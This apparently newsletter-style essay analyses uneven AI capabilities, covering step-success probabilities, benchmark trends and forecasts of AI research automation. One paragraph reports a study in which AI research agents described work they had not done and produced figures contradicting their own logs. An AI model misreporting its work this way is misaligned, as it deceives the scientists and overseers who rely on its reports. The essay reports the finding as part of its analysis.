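Suppose a job has 20 steps, every one of which has to succeed, and failures at different steps are independent. A model has a 99% chance of success at 18 of the steps and a 60% chance at the other two. It completes the whole job with probability

0.99¹⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 0.30

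Making the model perfect at the 18 steps it already does well raises this only to 0.6², or 36%. Leaving those steps alone and raising the other two to 90% gives

0.99¹⁸ × 0.9² ≈ 0.68

The average chance of success per step in the original job is 95.1%. A model with that chance at every step would complete the job 37% of the time instead of 30%. For any given average, the product of the steps' chances of success is largest when they are all equal. A forecaster who knows only a model's average ability will therefore tend to overestimate how often an uneven model finishes a job of this kind.

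The example also shows why benchmark scores can rise for a long time with little effect on the work people care about, and why that work can then change quickly. Progress at the 18 strong steps would raise scores on most tests but hardly increase the number of finished jobs. A later improvement at only two steps would more than double that number.

In real work, though, the model can retry a weak step if someone can tell that it failed. One retry at each of the two weak steps raises each step's success rate from 60% to 84%, and the chance of finishing the job from 30% to 59%. Retrying depends on a reliable check, so it helps a programmer with a good set of tests more than a researcher who has to decide which result is interesting.

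A person can also do the weak steps. If the person always gets them right, the job succeeds 83% of the time. When every step takes equally long, the person does only a tenth of the work, but the job can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the model becomes, unless the person's two steps also speed up. Companies may also redesign a job to avoid the weak steps, for instance by writing down facts that employees used to have to remember. And failures are often not independent. A model may get every later step wrong if it misinterprets a client's request, but have little trouble with any of them otherwise.

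### Will other fields follow mathematics?

Patel changed his mind about the pace of AI largely because models advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

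In a post that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Much of AI research produces numerical results. For example, a developer can compare two training methods by checking which gives a higher score for the same amount of computation. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, expects the effects to reach well beyond AI research and, according to Globes, calls mathematics a canary in the coal mine for science and society.

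The weak point in this argument is the cost and quality of the tests. A proof checker verified every step of the Riemann proof in minutes. A training experiment can occupy expensive hardware for weeks, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. Somebody also has to decide which score is worth raising. A model could become very good at experiments specified by someone else and still be poor at choosing which ones to run.

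After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI suggested that the intelligence the proof required might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Models might then prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. In June 2026, Understanding AI had proposed image understanding as a test of this. If models improved dramatically at mathematics and programming but only slightly at understanding images, truly general intelligence might still be far away, and progress might need a different network design.

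A Carnegie Mellon University study of how well AI systems do scientific research, described by Inc. Russia, also supports the doubters. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI systems worked on them with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because a model described work it had not done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the model's own logs. More time didn't help. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on a problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best system, spent a median of 1.3 hours.

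The judge in this study was GPT-6 Astra itself, and human scientists agreed with its quality verdicts only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain. Falsely reporting completed work is also different from lacking scientific ability. Lean would reject a proof that asserted a missing step, but a reader of a plasma physics paper has to check the logs to learn that nobody ran the simulation. This gives some reason to think that skill carries over from proofs to scientific research better than reliability does.

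Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait than Patel. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He and Patel disagree partly because they are forecasting different things, and automating every job is harder than matching the best expert in every field. Erdil's 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox describes a 60-year gap between computer multiplication and computer vision, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasting short delays.

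Recent delays have been far shorter. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which removes some of the doubt about images. In the same period, the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a difficult video game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months, according to Mantell and Stewart. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, better than most systems designed to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The gain extended to tasks the model had not been explicitly trained to do.

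Paid work shows the same pattern, with lower success rates. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI agents with professionals on freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rise over earlier models came from better software around the models. The best agent still failed on most projects, but a sixfold increase is what one would expect if weak areas follow strong ones after a delay.

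Not every weak area improves after mathematics does. Dai and Fan found that Anthropic's successors to Claude Opus 4.6 could count only much shorter rows of symbols than it could, even though they were better at mathematics. Developers have a commercial reason to improve robot control and freelance work, but almost none to make a model count 600 a's without a tool. The claim that weak areas improve after a delay is also hard to refute unless someone says how long the delay should be.

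The remaining weaknesses may also be harder to track than the old ones. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it comes close to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer but still falls well behind in important parts of many tasks. His article *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* says the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. He asked the model to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Finding out whether this was a good business could take a year, while checking how many r's are in "strawberry" takes a moment.

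In OpenAI's figures on its own research, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Together with the doubling of success on longer tasks since March, the 79% supports Patel's expectation that AI will take over much of AI research. The gap between the two rates shows that ability is uneven even within one company's technical work. The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models are strong wherever the work is abstract or checkable, since serving code is software, and a developer can test whether it runs. A likely explanation is that such code has to work with a large existing system whose requirements are only partly written down.

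If weak areas catch up after a delay, the success rate for serving code should now rise faster than the rate for monitoring, which has less room to improve. One month's figures are not enough to tell whether that is happening. A single success rate for "AI research" would be a poor basis for a forecast. The average of the two rates is 52%, but a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about 20% of the time if the two were independent.

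In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho made separate forecasts for different parts of his job. He gave AI a 10% chance of being able to reproduce an interactive web page for a complex economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. For analysing some data and writing an article worth publishing, with up to two rounds of staff comments, his estimates were 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029. His median dates for the two tasks are at least a year apart, even though both are part of the same job.
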